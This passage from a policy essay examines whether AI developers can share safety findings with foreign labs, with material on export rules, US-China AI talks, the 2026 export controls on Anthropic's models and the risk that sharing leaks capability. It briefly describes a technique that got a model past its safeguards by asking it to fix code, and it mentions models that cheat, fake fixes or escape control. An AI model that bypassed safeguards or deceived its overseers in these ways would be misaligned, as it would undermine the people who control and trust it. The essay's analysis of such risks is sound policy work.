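The table applies these rules to the invented finding, on the assumption that the method is not on the control list.

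| What the developer does | Probable position under the Commerce Department's rules |
|---|---|
| Publishes the method on its website | Outside the rules, so no licence |
| Sends a draft to a Chinese co-author, intending to publish it | Outside the rules, so no licence |
| Explains the unpublished failed variants to a Chinese engineer on its own staff in California | A deemed export, but no licence for technology that is not on the control list |
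| Explains the failed variants privately to a Chinese lab that is not on the Entity List | Covered by the rules, but a licence only if the use is one that the rules restrict |
| Explains the failed variants privately to Zhipu | Licence required |

The first and last rows show how a public paper can need no licence while a private briefing on the same work does. Zhipu's engineers can read the paper, and if the developer calls them and explains only what is in it, the developer is still passing on published information. It begins to export controlled technology when an engineer asks why an earlier version failed and it gives an answer that the paper left out. A briefing is useful largely because people can ask such questions, so a lawyer would have trouble keeping one within the exclusion.

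Export rules would restrict the encryption weaknesses more tightly. The control list includes technology for developing systems that defeat encryption, so OpenAI would probably need a licence to explain its methods privately to any Chinese company. If it published them in full, the rules would no longer apply, although the harm would be much greater. The exclusion for published material exists to protect open science and applies however dangerous the material is.

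The rules thus discourage private sharing with foreign labs, which lets a developer choose its audience, but do not restrict publication. A developer worried about the law might publish a finding that it would have preferred to share with only a few foreign labs, or tell nobody. The government could instead license a private briefing, with conditions on who attends and how they may use the information. The Pentagon and the State and Energy departments can review Commerce licence applications, and under a 1995 executive order applications should be resolved or referred to the president within 90 days. Ninety days is acceptable for a research exchange but much too slow for a warning about an escaped AI agent.

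The department can also change what it controls at short notice. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) mentions that the department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic in June. These restrictions concerned the company's models, not its safety findings.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed on the talks in November 2023. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The meeting produced no joint statement and no exchange of safety methods. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should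 control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration gave the subject to the Treasury. On 20 September 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips. Bessent said the next day that he and Vice Premier He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent then wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents or non-state hackers.

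Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. By the next day, the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI") that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry described much the same outcome, with a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits.

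The channel and the dialogue could carry different things. The US government might use the channel to warn China that an American AI agent has entered a Chinese network, list the addresses it is using and give an assurance that nobody ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that without such a channel it is unclear how either government would convince the other of this. The message would contain no training method and hardly any technical detail, so it would give away very little capability, but it would also do nothing to stop the next agent from escaping.

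Safety findings are more likely to be shared through the dialogue. Earlier in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. That description would cover a good test for whether a model cheats or conceals what it is doing. But "best practices" could equally mean general advice to test models carefully, which China's labs can already find in published papers.

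Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, a broader version of the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's describes an exchange of test methods, and it is unclear whether the new dialogue has formally met. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen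 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

So the government channel can in principle carry alerts, but it can carry technical findings only if officials give it that job. Even the alerts need more work. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments have not published a definition of an incident either. An investor quoted by The Straits Times wondered whether it would include a stolen model or a market crash. If only catastrophes count, most of this year's escaped agents would not have triggered an alert.

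Running the channel through the Treasury also limits what it can do. Bessent and He Lifeng manage the trade relationship, and each has the authority to make the other side listen, but neither can judge whether a test for deception reveals too much about how to train a model. For that they would need people from CAISI, the NSA or the labs, and Chinese counterparts who could take the answer back to companies such as DeepSeek. A line between two ministries can't replace the exchanges between specialists that let American and Chinese nuclear laboratories learn from each other.

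### Whether the government would pass findings on

Critics of the view can point to the condition of CAISSI, which is short of money, has no permanent head and no longer publishes. In April, the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of the appointment. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two former officials who say that CAISSI's staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics will now shape CAISSI's findings, or that CAISSI will mute them to please the technology industry.

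In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to halt its public assessments while agencies put the executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House had also made it take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. Analysts told the newspaper that a civilian agency could share findings with the public and other researchers, and that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies took more control. This may be the most important objection to giving government the findings first for a developer that wants other labs to hear of a remedy, since the agencies best able to judge the danger of a finding are also the least used to sharing.

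Officials also disagree about who should do the work. Some resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group a job that CAISSI was already doing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISSI's powers, while David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow the industry. CNA carried a report that the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and another White House official to help run CAISSI, and that the White House later attributed the planned transfer of CAISSI staff to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A developer that brought a finding to the government this autumn might have had to choose among CAISSI, the NSA, the Treasury's clearinghouse and the director of national intelligence, whom Trump put in charge of AI in October.

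Supporters have reasonable answers to some of these objections. Closer ties to the White House might bring CAISSI more influence and money. The NSA has the technical staff that CAISSI lacks, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency able to test the best models for dangerous abilities. A bill that the House science committee unanimously approved in June would give CAISSI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year, double its present budget. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISSI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. These are arguments for fixing CAISSI, but a developer deciding what to do this month still has to deal with it as it is.

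Money would not remove the temptation to keep a useful secret. In 1974, IBM researchers designing the Data Encryption Standard, an American cipher, knew of a powerful way to break ciphers by comparing how small changes in a message alter its scrambled form. They made their cipher resistant to the technique but, after discussions with the NSA, kept it secret. The IBM cryptographer Don Coppersmith explained 20 years later that publishing it would have weakened America's advantage over other countries. Two Israeli cryptographers rediscovered the technique and published it around 1990. By then, designers elsewhere had built ciphers that it could break, including one from the Japanese telephone company NTT. The government had received the finding first, protected the American standard and left others exposed, including people in a friendly country.

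The NSA has also kept secret some software flaws that it could use for spying. One of them, in Microsoft Windows, leaked in April 2017 after the agency reportedly used it for more than five years. Microsoft had issued a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it, and in May a cyberattack that used the flaw shut down computers in British hospitals. Later that year the government published the rules agencies use to decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret. The executive order of June 2026 contains no such rules for safety findings.

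Governments have less reason to keep an alignment method secret, because they can't use it to spy on each other. But an agency might want to use knowledge of how to trick a model or make it misbehave against a foreign army's AI systems. Officials who learned of such a weakness would have a reason to keep it from American developers too, because the fix could spread abroad.

Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software often set a deadline to limit delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, generally gives the maker 90 days to produce a repair before it publishes the details. An AI developer could similarly give officials a finding, ask whether any working system needed protection, and publish after 90 days unless they gave a specific reason to wait. This would give the government time to use its advantages without letting the finding stay hidden in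 an agency that has stopped publishing. In the invented case, delaying the remedy by about 90 days would also preserve most of the developer's lead.

The executive order would not prevent the company from publishing on the ninety-first day, and a paper on a general training method needs no export licence. But the company's dependence on the government might prevent it. An administration that buys a developer's products, decides who may use its models abroad and can delay its releases can discourage it from publishing without a law.

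## Requests that were refused, and the reasons given

A developer that wanted to share a safety finding with a foreign lab could ask the State Department to pass it on, or to confirm that the company was free to send it. There is no known public report of the department refusing such a request from an American developer or one of its employees. The department may have refused someone in private, or someone may have mentioned a refusal in a podcast, in testimony or in a post that few people noticed.

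If such a refusal did surface, its significance would depend on what the developer had asked for. If diplomats declined to pass on a message about a training method, that would not stop the company from publishing the method. Refusing a licence would create a legal barrier, but few alignment methods would need a licence from the department.

The State Department's public positions on AI give little indication of how it would answer. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June a senior department official described continuing conversations with allies, although the administration opposes working with international governing bodies on AI rules. The Standard's *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech* reports that in July Secretary of State Marco Rubio cabled diplomats talking points to calm allies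 who feared that Washington could switch off American AI at will. He also told the diplomats to promote American AI products. Neither statement dealt with telling a foreign lab how to make its models safer.

The three other cases on record from 2026 all concern model access. A company or government can refuse access to a model and still publish everything it knows about making the model safe. But some of the reasons for these refusals would also apply to safety findings.

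### The request in Singapore

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that a Chinese think tank had asked Anthropic in Singapore for access to Mythos and that Anthropic had declined. At the time, Anthropic was limiting Mythos to selected partners.

AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, said Anthropic had to refuse Chinese requests, given its dealings with the US government. It also claimed that export restrictions already covered access to models over the internet. But according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), export-control experts told Reuters in June that the regulations do not control remote use, in which someone sends a model questions and gets answers but never receives the model itself.

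The law is therefore a doubtful explanation for the refusal, and Anthropic's own policy is a better one. In the same month, Anthropic published its argument for keeping the most capable systems in democracies. It was also withholding Mythos from nearly all of its American customers, so giving the think tank access would have been a remarkable exception.

The think tank could have used Mythos to search other people's software for flaws, which a written account of how Anthropic measures a model's hacking ability would not have let it do. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would have answered a request for such an account. Some Chinese groups and American labs do discuss safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters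 in October and briefed its technical staff. But because the visitors gave the briefing, the visit does not show that OpenAI told them anything it had not already published.

### The June export controls

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either version, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for all customers.

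Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. They had got Fable to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix whatever was wrong with it.

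Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable did very little to keep this ability from them.

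Officials had other reasons to worry. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos. The company then disclosed that about 50 more already had it, and took days to name them, two White House officials said in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust — and then its flagship product*. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly withdrew that company's access, but officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA were by then pushing for export controls.

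People on Anthropic's side dispute much of this. One told the newspaper that the company had shared the partner's name with the government and that nobody had threatened export controls before 12 June. A source quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said officials had given it no details. The sources for Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) partly blamed personality clashes. For instance, administration officials were annoyed that Anthropic had enlisted a security expert they considered a "radical Democrat".

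Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, asked for British citizens and companies to be exempted from the controls, according to a New York Post story reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). An unnamed administration official called exempting any country, even a close ally, "completely illogical", and said the United States was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users everywhere. The official was speaking to a newspaper, not giving a formal reply, but Britain got no exemption before the controls ended for everyone.

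### The legal dispute

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the June order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

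The order relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence and on a 2018 law about emerging technology. Lawyers and members of Congress have raised several objections:

- Customers use the models remotely, which may not count as an export at all.
- According to a blog essay in the Harvard Law Review, the letter did not explain what a military intelligence service could do with the models.
- Four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had gone through the consultation with other agencies and the public notice that the 2018 law requires for controls on emerging technology. Their letter, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), also asked whether other models with the same abilities remained unrestricted.

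According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, and that such assessments are made at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Anthropic, however, reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since a strong safeguard may still be too weak for a very dangerous model, but the department has not published the assessment that would settle the question.

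*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software. That argument seems hard to make for Fable, which many people could use but nobody could download. It is much easier to make for a published safety paper. A court could therefore uphold the government's power over remote use of a model without giving it any power over published research.

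### Foreign staff

The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, because the rule on deemed exports covers people working inside the United States. They lost access to both models for about two and a half weeks, so any safety researcher the order covered could no longer test the company's strongest model. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that in 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. That figure overstates how many people such an order could affect, since it includes citizens and permanent residents.

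The controls could have reduced safety findings most directly by keeping some engineers from running models, since an engineer who cannot run a model cannot measure how often it cheats. The engineer could still read a colleague's results unless those were also controlled. Just Security warns that some would be, for instance when a test of whether a model can help make a chemical weapon produces useful instructions. Administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, but companies objected and the June executive order left the idea out.

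Just Security recommends checking individual employees instead, with the strictest checks for those who can move a model's weights or turn off its safeguards. A Chinese researcher studying faked bug fixes would then need much less scrutiny than one running weapons tests. The checks would add time and paperwork for the company but would not stop the research.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of attempts, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).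 He was not using the word in its technical sense, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the two sides had been negotiating over alignment research.

Throughout the dispute, Anthropic published safety findings about the models that foreigners could not use. On the day of the order, it announced that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. On 30 June, the day before it put Fable back online, it explained how its classifiers work and proposed a way to score jailbreaks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By these measures, Amazon's technique was easy to use but gave an attacker almost nothing new, if Anthropic's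 tests are right.

A lab in Beijing could read all of this. The government had restricted the model but not what its developer published about safety, which is good evidence that the two can be treated separately. It is not evidence that officials would tolerate any publication, though, because Anthropic released only general descriptions, and those descriptions supported its case for getting the models back.

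The controls may have made companies warier of sharing findings with the government. Amazon's report was a safety finding, since it described a way around a safeguard, and Anthropic's main product was offline within days of officials receiving it. Another developer might conclude that telling Washington about a weakness, especially in its own model, would hurt its business. Anthropic did the opposite, at least publicly, and promised to notify the government quickly of serious jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response, and let officials test models and safeguards before release. It made these promises while it needed the government's approval, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would offer freely.

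### The request to withhold models from British testers

The third case concerns AISI, the British government's testing institute. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to Politico's account in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

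CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says the White House made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This makes sense for a model that is good at hacking, because anyone who has it can look for flaws that American agencies have not yet fixed. A senior official also told Politico that the developers were American companies and that the government had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. The claim about policy is hard to check. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June and also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but American officials may have seen both models first.

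Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organisations had access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described the refusal as part of a pattern, as it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. It is unclear whether Anthropic was following the White House's request or had decided on its own to keep the model in the United States.

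The White House asked for a delay, not a permanent ban, and it did not ask the companies to stop telling AISI about their research. OpenAI could still have sent the institute a paper on how it had reduced cheating in a model that AISI was not yet allowed to test. But AISI's testers need the models to produce their own safety findings. If they receive a model only after the Americans have finished with it, they have less time to find faults before its public release and lose the chance to warn other developers early.

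### Which reasons would apply to a safety finding

The table sorts the reasons by what officials, companies or their associates actually gave, and marks the explanations that are only inferences.

| Reason | Singapore request | June controls | AISI request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Claimed by a commentator, but doubtful | Binding order on disputed authority | None given |
| Security | Likely, given the limits on Mythos | Given by Lutnick | Given by the White House |
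| Competition | Fits Anthropic's policy on China | None given | None given |
| Distrust | Likely, but undocumented | Given by unnamed officials | None given |
| No responsible official | No sign of this | Unclear who could restore access | No sign of this |

Only the June controls had legal force, and they covered the models, so they would not have stopped the invented developer from publishing its remedy for cheating. Still, both developers had good reason to treat the White House's September request about AISI as more than a suggestion. In July, Kessler had told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not cooperate.

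The security reason depends heavily on what the recipient would get. A foreign intelligence service could use Mythos to look for a way into an American network on the day it received the model, but it could not use a sentence that discourages cheating during training for that purpose. The security reason applies better to an unrepaired jailbreak, a safety finding that an attacker can use immediately.

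In a much older case, according to RAND, the United States refused to share a safety technology itself. American policymakers did not give Pakistan the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons because they feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to handle its arsenal more dangerously. Nobody gave this kind of reason in the three AI cases. It would apply to an alignment method that made a foreign government confident enough to use AI for something it would otherwise have considered too risky.

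None of the officials said they were protecting an American company from its competitors. Senators worried that the controls would help those competitors. In an August letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), they noted that the share price of a Chinese lab on the Entity List roughly doubled after the June suspension. They also noted that the company OpenAI's models broke into in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American ones kept refusing to help. The share price may have risen for other reasons, but the second example is harder to dismiss. Competition would matter more for a full training recipe, which is closer to what Anthropic removed from METR's report.

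Distrust mainly affects private sharing. Officials who thought Anthropic had lost track of who was using Mythos would probably doubt its assurance that a foreign lab would use a confidential method only for safety. Publishing a paper requires no such assurance, because anyone can use it for any purpose.

A request can also fail without anyone deciding against it, because no official is responsible for it. In June, the House members had to ask who in the administration could restore access to Anthropic's models. The company was dealing with several agencies that were sometimes at odds, according to an Axios newsletter. The problem is worse for exchanges with China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the US and Chinese governments are trying to agree on limits for AI without the offices and procedures needed to develop and carry out such agreements.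 A developer that asked for help sending a safety finding to a Chinese lab might get no answer, which would leave even less of a public record than a refusal.

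## Whether safety findings give away capability

Developers and governments have more reason to withhold a safety finding if it helps the recipient do something besides make models safer. A finding can leak capability by making the recipient's product more reliable, and so easier to sell, or by revealing how the sender trains its models. It might also expose weaknesses in the sender's safeguards to attackers, or give the recipient firmer control over what its model says, which some governments want for censorship.

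Customers pay more readily to avoid everyday failures than rare disasters, but some findings help with both. A comment under the forum post *On closed door AI safety research* gives the example of a model that diverts its owner's computing power to an unauthorised task. The diversion wastes money and may also be an early sign of a much worse failure.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists from several regions, holds that certain safety advances give hardly any competitive edge. It compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. However, makers of self-driving cars have kept crash data private, partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, according to 2025 interviews cited in the forum post. AI developers may resemble the carmakers more, because their customers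 also notice many of the failures that safety research prevents.

Labs worry about revealing their training methods. According to the same post, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. *Total research transparency would be nice*, another forum post, complains that outside evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. Secrecy may work better against foreign labs than domestic ones. A former OpenAI employee quoted in the first post said breakthroughs tend to spread informally, which helps labs in the same city but probably not labs in China.

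A leaked weakness is usually useful for less time than a leaked training method. Once the developer has repaired a jailbreak, its description is of little use against that model, but a better training method remains useful for as long as labs train models that way.

### A published method that DeepSeek used

The clearest case of a rival copying a safety method involves Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. In this variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, an AI, instead of people, compares the model's answers according to a written set of principles. Anthropic designed it to make models harmless, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that models trained with this and similar methods also do better on some reasoning tasks and make fewer things up.

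The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek used Anthropic's method. A program can check an answer in mathematics or coding, but not whether an essay is any good. For tasks like essay writing, DeepSeek had its model judge answers several times and used the resulting votes as the training signal. The company reported notable effects on alignment and a significant improvement in subjective evaluations, and called this way of training "of paramount importance" for models that improve themselves. Anthropic's method had helped with the general training problem of rewarding good work that no program can check.

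It is hard to tell how much DeepSeek gained from Constitutional AI. The company did not quantify the improvement, though it did report that training an earlier model on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1, raised the earlier model's score from 31.1 to 37.4 percent on a coding test and from 74.6 to 83.2 on a mathematics test. The gain from Constitutional AI also depended on DeepSeek already having a good judge. On a test of judging ability, its model scored 87.0, or 89.6 when it voted six times, while the best Claude model tested scored 88.7. A lab with a weaker model would probably have gained less from the same paper. About two years passed between Anthropic's paper and DeepSeek's report, although DeepSeek may have started using the method earlier.

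DeepSeek continued its work on AI judges with *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which describes a judge that writes its own principles and criticisms before it scores an answer. Sampling several judgements and combining them could improve a 27-billion-parameter model more than making it larger would, in comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters. The method resembles Constitutional AI, but that doesn't prove DeepSeek got the idea there.

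A lab can also use another developer's model as a judge. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against set criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. That would be a misuse of model access. Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek, a number that *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* considers quite small for training a language model.

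Economists would expect some copying of this kind. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that intangible goods such as algorithms spill over to other companies more often than other assets do, which probably leads labs to do too little exploratory safety research.

### The ratings by Bucknall and colleagues

The April 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues is the fullest attempt to work out which safety research is safe to share with a rival country. Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. They looked at why rivals have cooperated on strategic technology before and how American and Chinese researchers cooperate on AI now. They drew on game theory to identify four risks, then judged how far each risk applied to four areas of research in which cooperation had begun or had prominent supporters.

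| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

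Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, for instance that a training run used no more than an agreed amount of computing power. It is well suited to sharing because checking a system doesn't improve it, and because the two sides can agree in advance on what they will check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries may fly over one another's territory only with sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre may learn how the owner protects it, and a partner who helps design the check may build in a hidden way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

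Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They rate lowest on every risk because they mostly consist of what everyone already knows. The main danger is political, since countries and companies sometimes promote standards that favour themselves.

Shared infrastructure, meaning computers and software, can serve almost any purpose. A cluster of chips that two governments buy for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model, although a partner is more likely to notice misuse on a shared machine.

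Evaluations measure what a model can do or how it behaves. To find the limit of a dangerous ability, testers need ways to draw out a model's best performance, and these methods can also improve products. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have the instruction built in. A test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for. Bucknall and colleagues still rate the leakage as minimal to moderate, because it is small compared with what labs achieve by working on capability directly.

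These ratings are expert judgements, and the paper does not measure how many weeks a rival gained from any piece of research. It also leaves the benefits of cooperation in each area for others to study. That omission matters most for protocols, because a document that contains only common knowledge gives away nothing but may not make the rival's models much safer either. The paper focuses more on joint work, which carries a greater risk of exposure and sabotage than handing over a finished result.

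### Alignment methods as tools for censorship

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. Alignment methods make a model follow somebody's intentions, whether those intentions are good or bad. The training that makes a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb can also make it refuse to discuss a massacre. They count this as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, or when it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see what has happened.

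A censor can intervene at three stages. Filtering the training data requires the most computing power and skill, but it has the deepest effect, because a model cannot repeat a fact that was not in its training data unless somebody supplies it later. Training the model on feedback requires less of both, and methods based on written principles are especially convenient, since changing a principle is easier than collecting thousands of new human judgements. Adding hidden instructions and filters to a finished model requires the least, but doesn't change the underlying model.

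Ball and Hackemann give examples from each stage. Chinese companies filter their training data for keywords linked to subverting state power. China's internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the refusals concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times reporters watched the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" Grok answers he disliked, and Grok's answers changed soon afterwards, apparently because of new hidden instructions. Some of the changes also led Grok to praise Hitler.

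Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of having Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. If so, an American model helped directly with Chinese censorship, but through access to the model rather than through a published finding.

Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because badly aligned models also hurt people and the danger grows as models act more independently. They also consider the objection that a government can censor AI without alignment methods, for instance by banning foreign models. The best reply to their argument as a case against sharing is that the censors in their examples already have what they need in familiar tools such as keyword lists, questions to refuse, output filters and hidden instructions. A new paper on how to stop models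 from faking repairs would add almost nothing to these tools.

That reply fails for research that makes refusals harder to get around. Ball and Hackemann note that some people see jailbreaks as a safeguard for freedom, like VPNs that bypass internet censorship. If a Chinese lab adopted a better defence against jailbreaks, terrorists would find its model harder to misuse, but students would also find it harder to get the model to discuss Tiananmen Square.

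Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reach a similar conclusion about much more powerful future systems. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse by humans more likely, but that some approaches need not. They treat the size of this trade-off as an empirical question. To reduce misuse, they recommend robustness, good governance and AI control (limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned). However, robustness protects a model's owner from hostile users, so it does not help users when the owner is the censor.

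### Four kinds of finding

Bucknall and colleagues do not rate interpretability results, which describe the computations inside a model, or training recipes, though labs might well want to share both. The table lists both alongside verification methods and test designs.

| Kind of finding | How it could make a rival's models more capable | Other cost of sharing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification method | Hardly at all, if both sides fix what they will check | May expose a data centre's security | Expert judgement |
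| Test design | Ways to draw out a model's best performance, and a score to aim for | May contain knowledge about weapons, or be spoiled by publication | Expert judgement |
| Interpretability result | May show engineers why a model fails | May show how to disable a safeguard | Sources disagree |
| Training recipe | Improves the model directly and saves failed experiments | May give firmer control over what a model says | DeepSeek's use of Constitutional AI |

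Interpretability is the hardest of these to classify. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* puts it among the methods that add little capability, while *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) calls it dual-use. Suppose a lab finds a pattern inside its model that appears just before the model cheats. A rival that found the same pattern in its own model could use it to detect cheating. It could also trace which training tasks teach the model to cheat, replace them, and end up with a model that programs better. But the pattern would probably look different in another company's model, so the rival would still have to search for it. An interpretability result therefore probably gives away less than a recipe the rival can apply at once.

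The *Pigouvian* paper also proposes replacing some of this judgement with measurement. A fund would pay for safety research only if the work's measured correlation with general capability stayed below a threshold. Research with a correlation of zero makes models safer without making them more capable. The threshold can be higher if the research improves safety a lot for each unit of capability leakage, or if dangerous systems are still a long way from use. It has to be lower if much of the safety work remains to be done. The same reasoning would let a lab share more freely when the models that could exploit a finding are years away. But the argument is mathematical, and a lab deciding whether to publish would need the correlation for its particular finding, which the paper does not provide.

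These kinds of findings also overlap. A test design reveals part of a recipe if it lists the training tasks that inspired it. A summary of a recipe's general result may reveal less than a detailed test does.

### A break-even example

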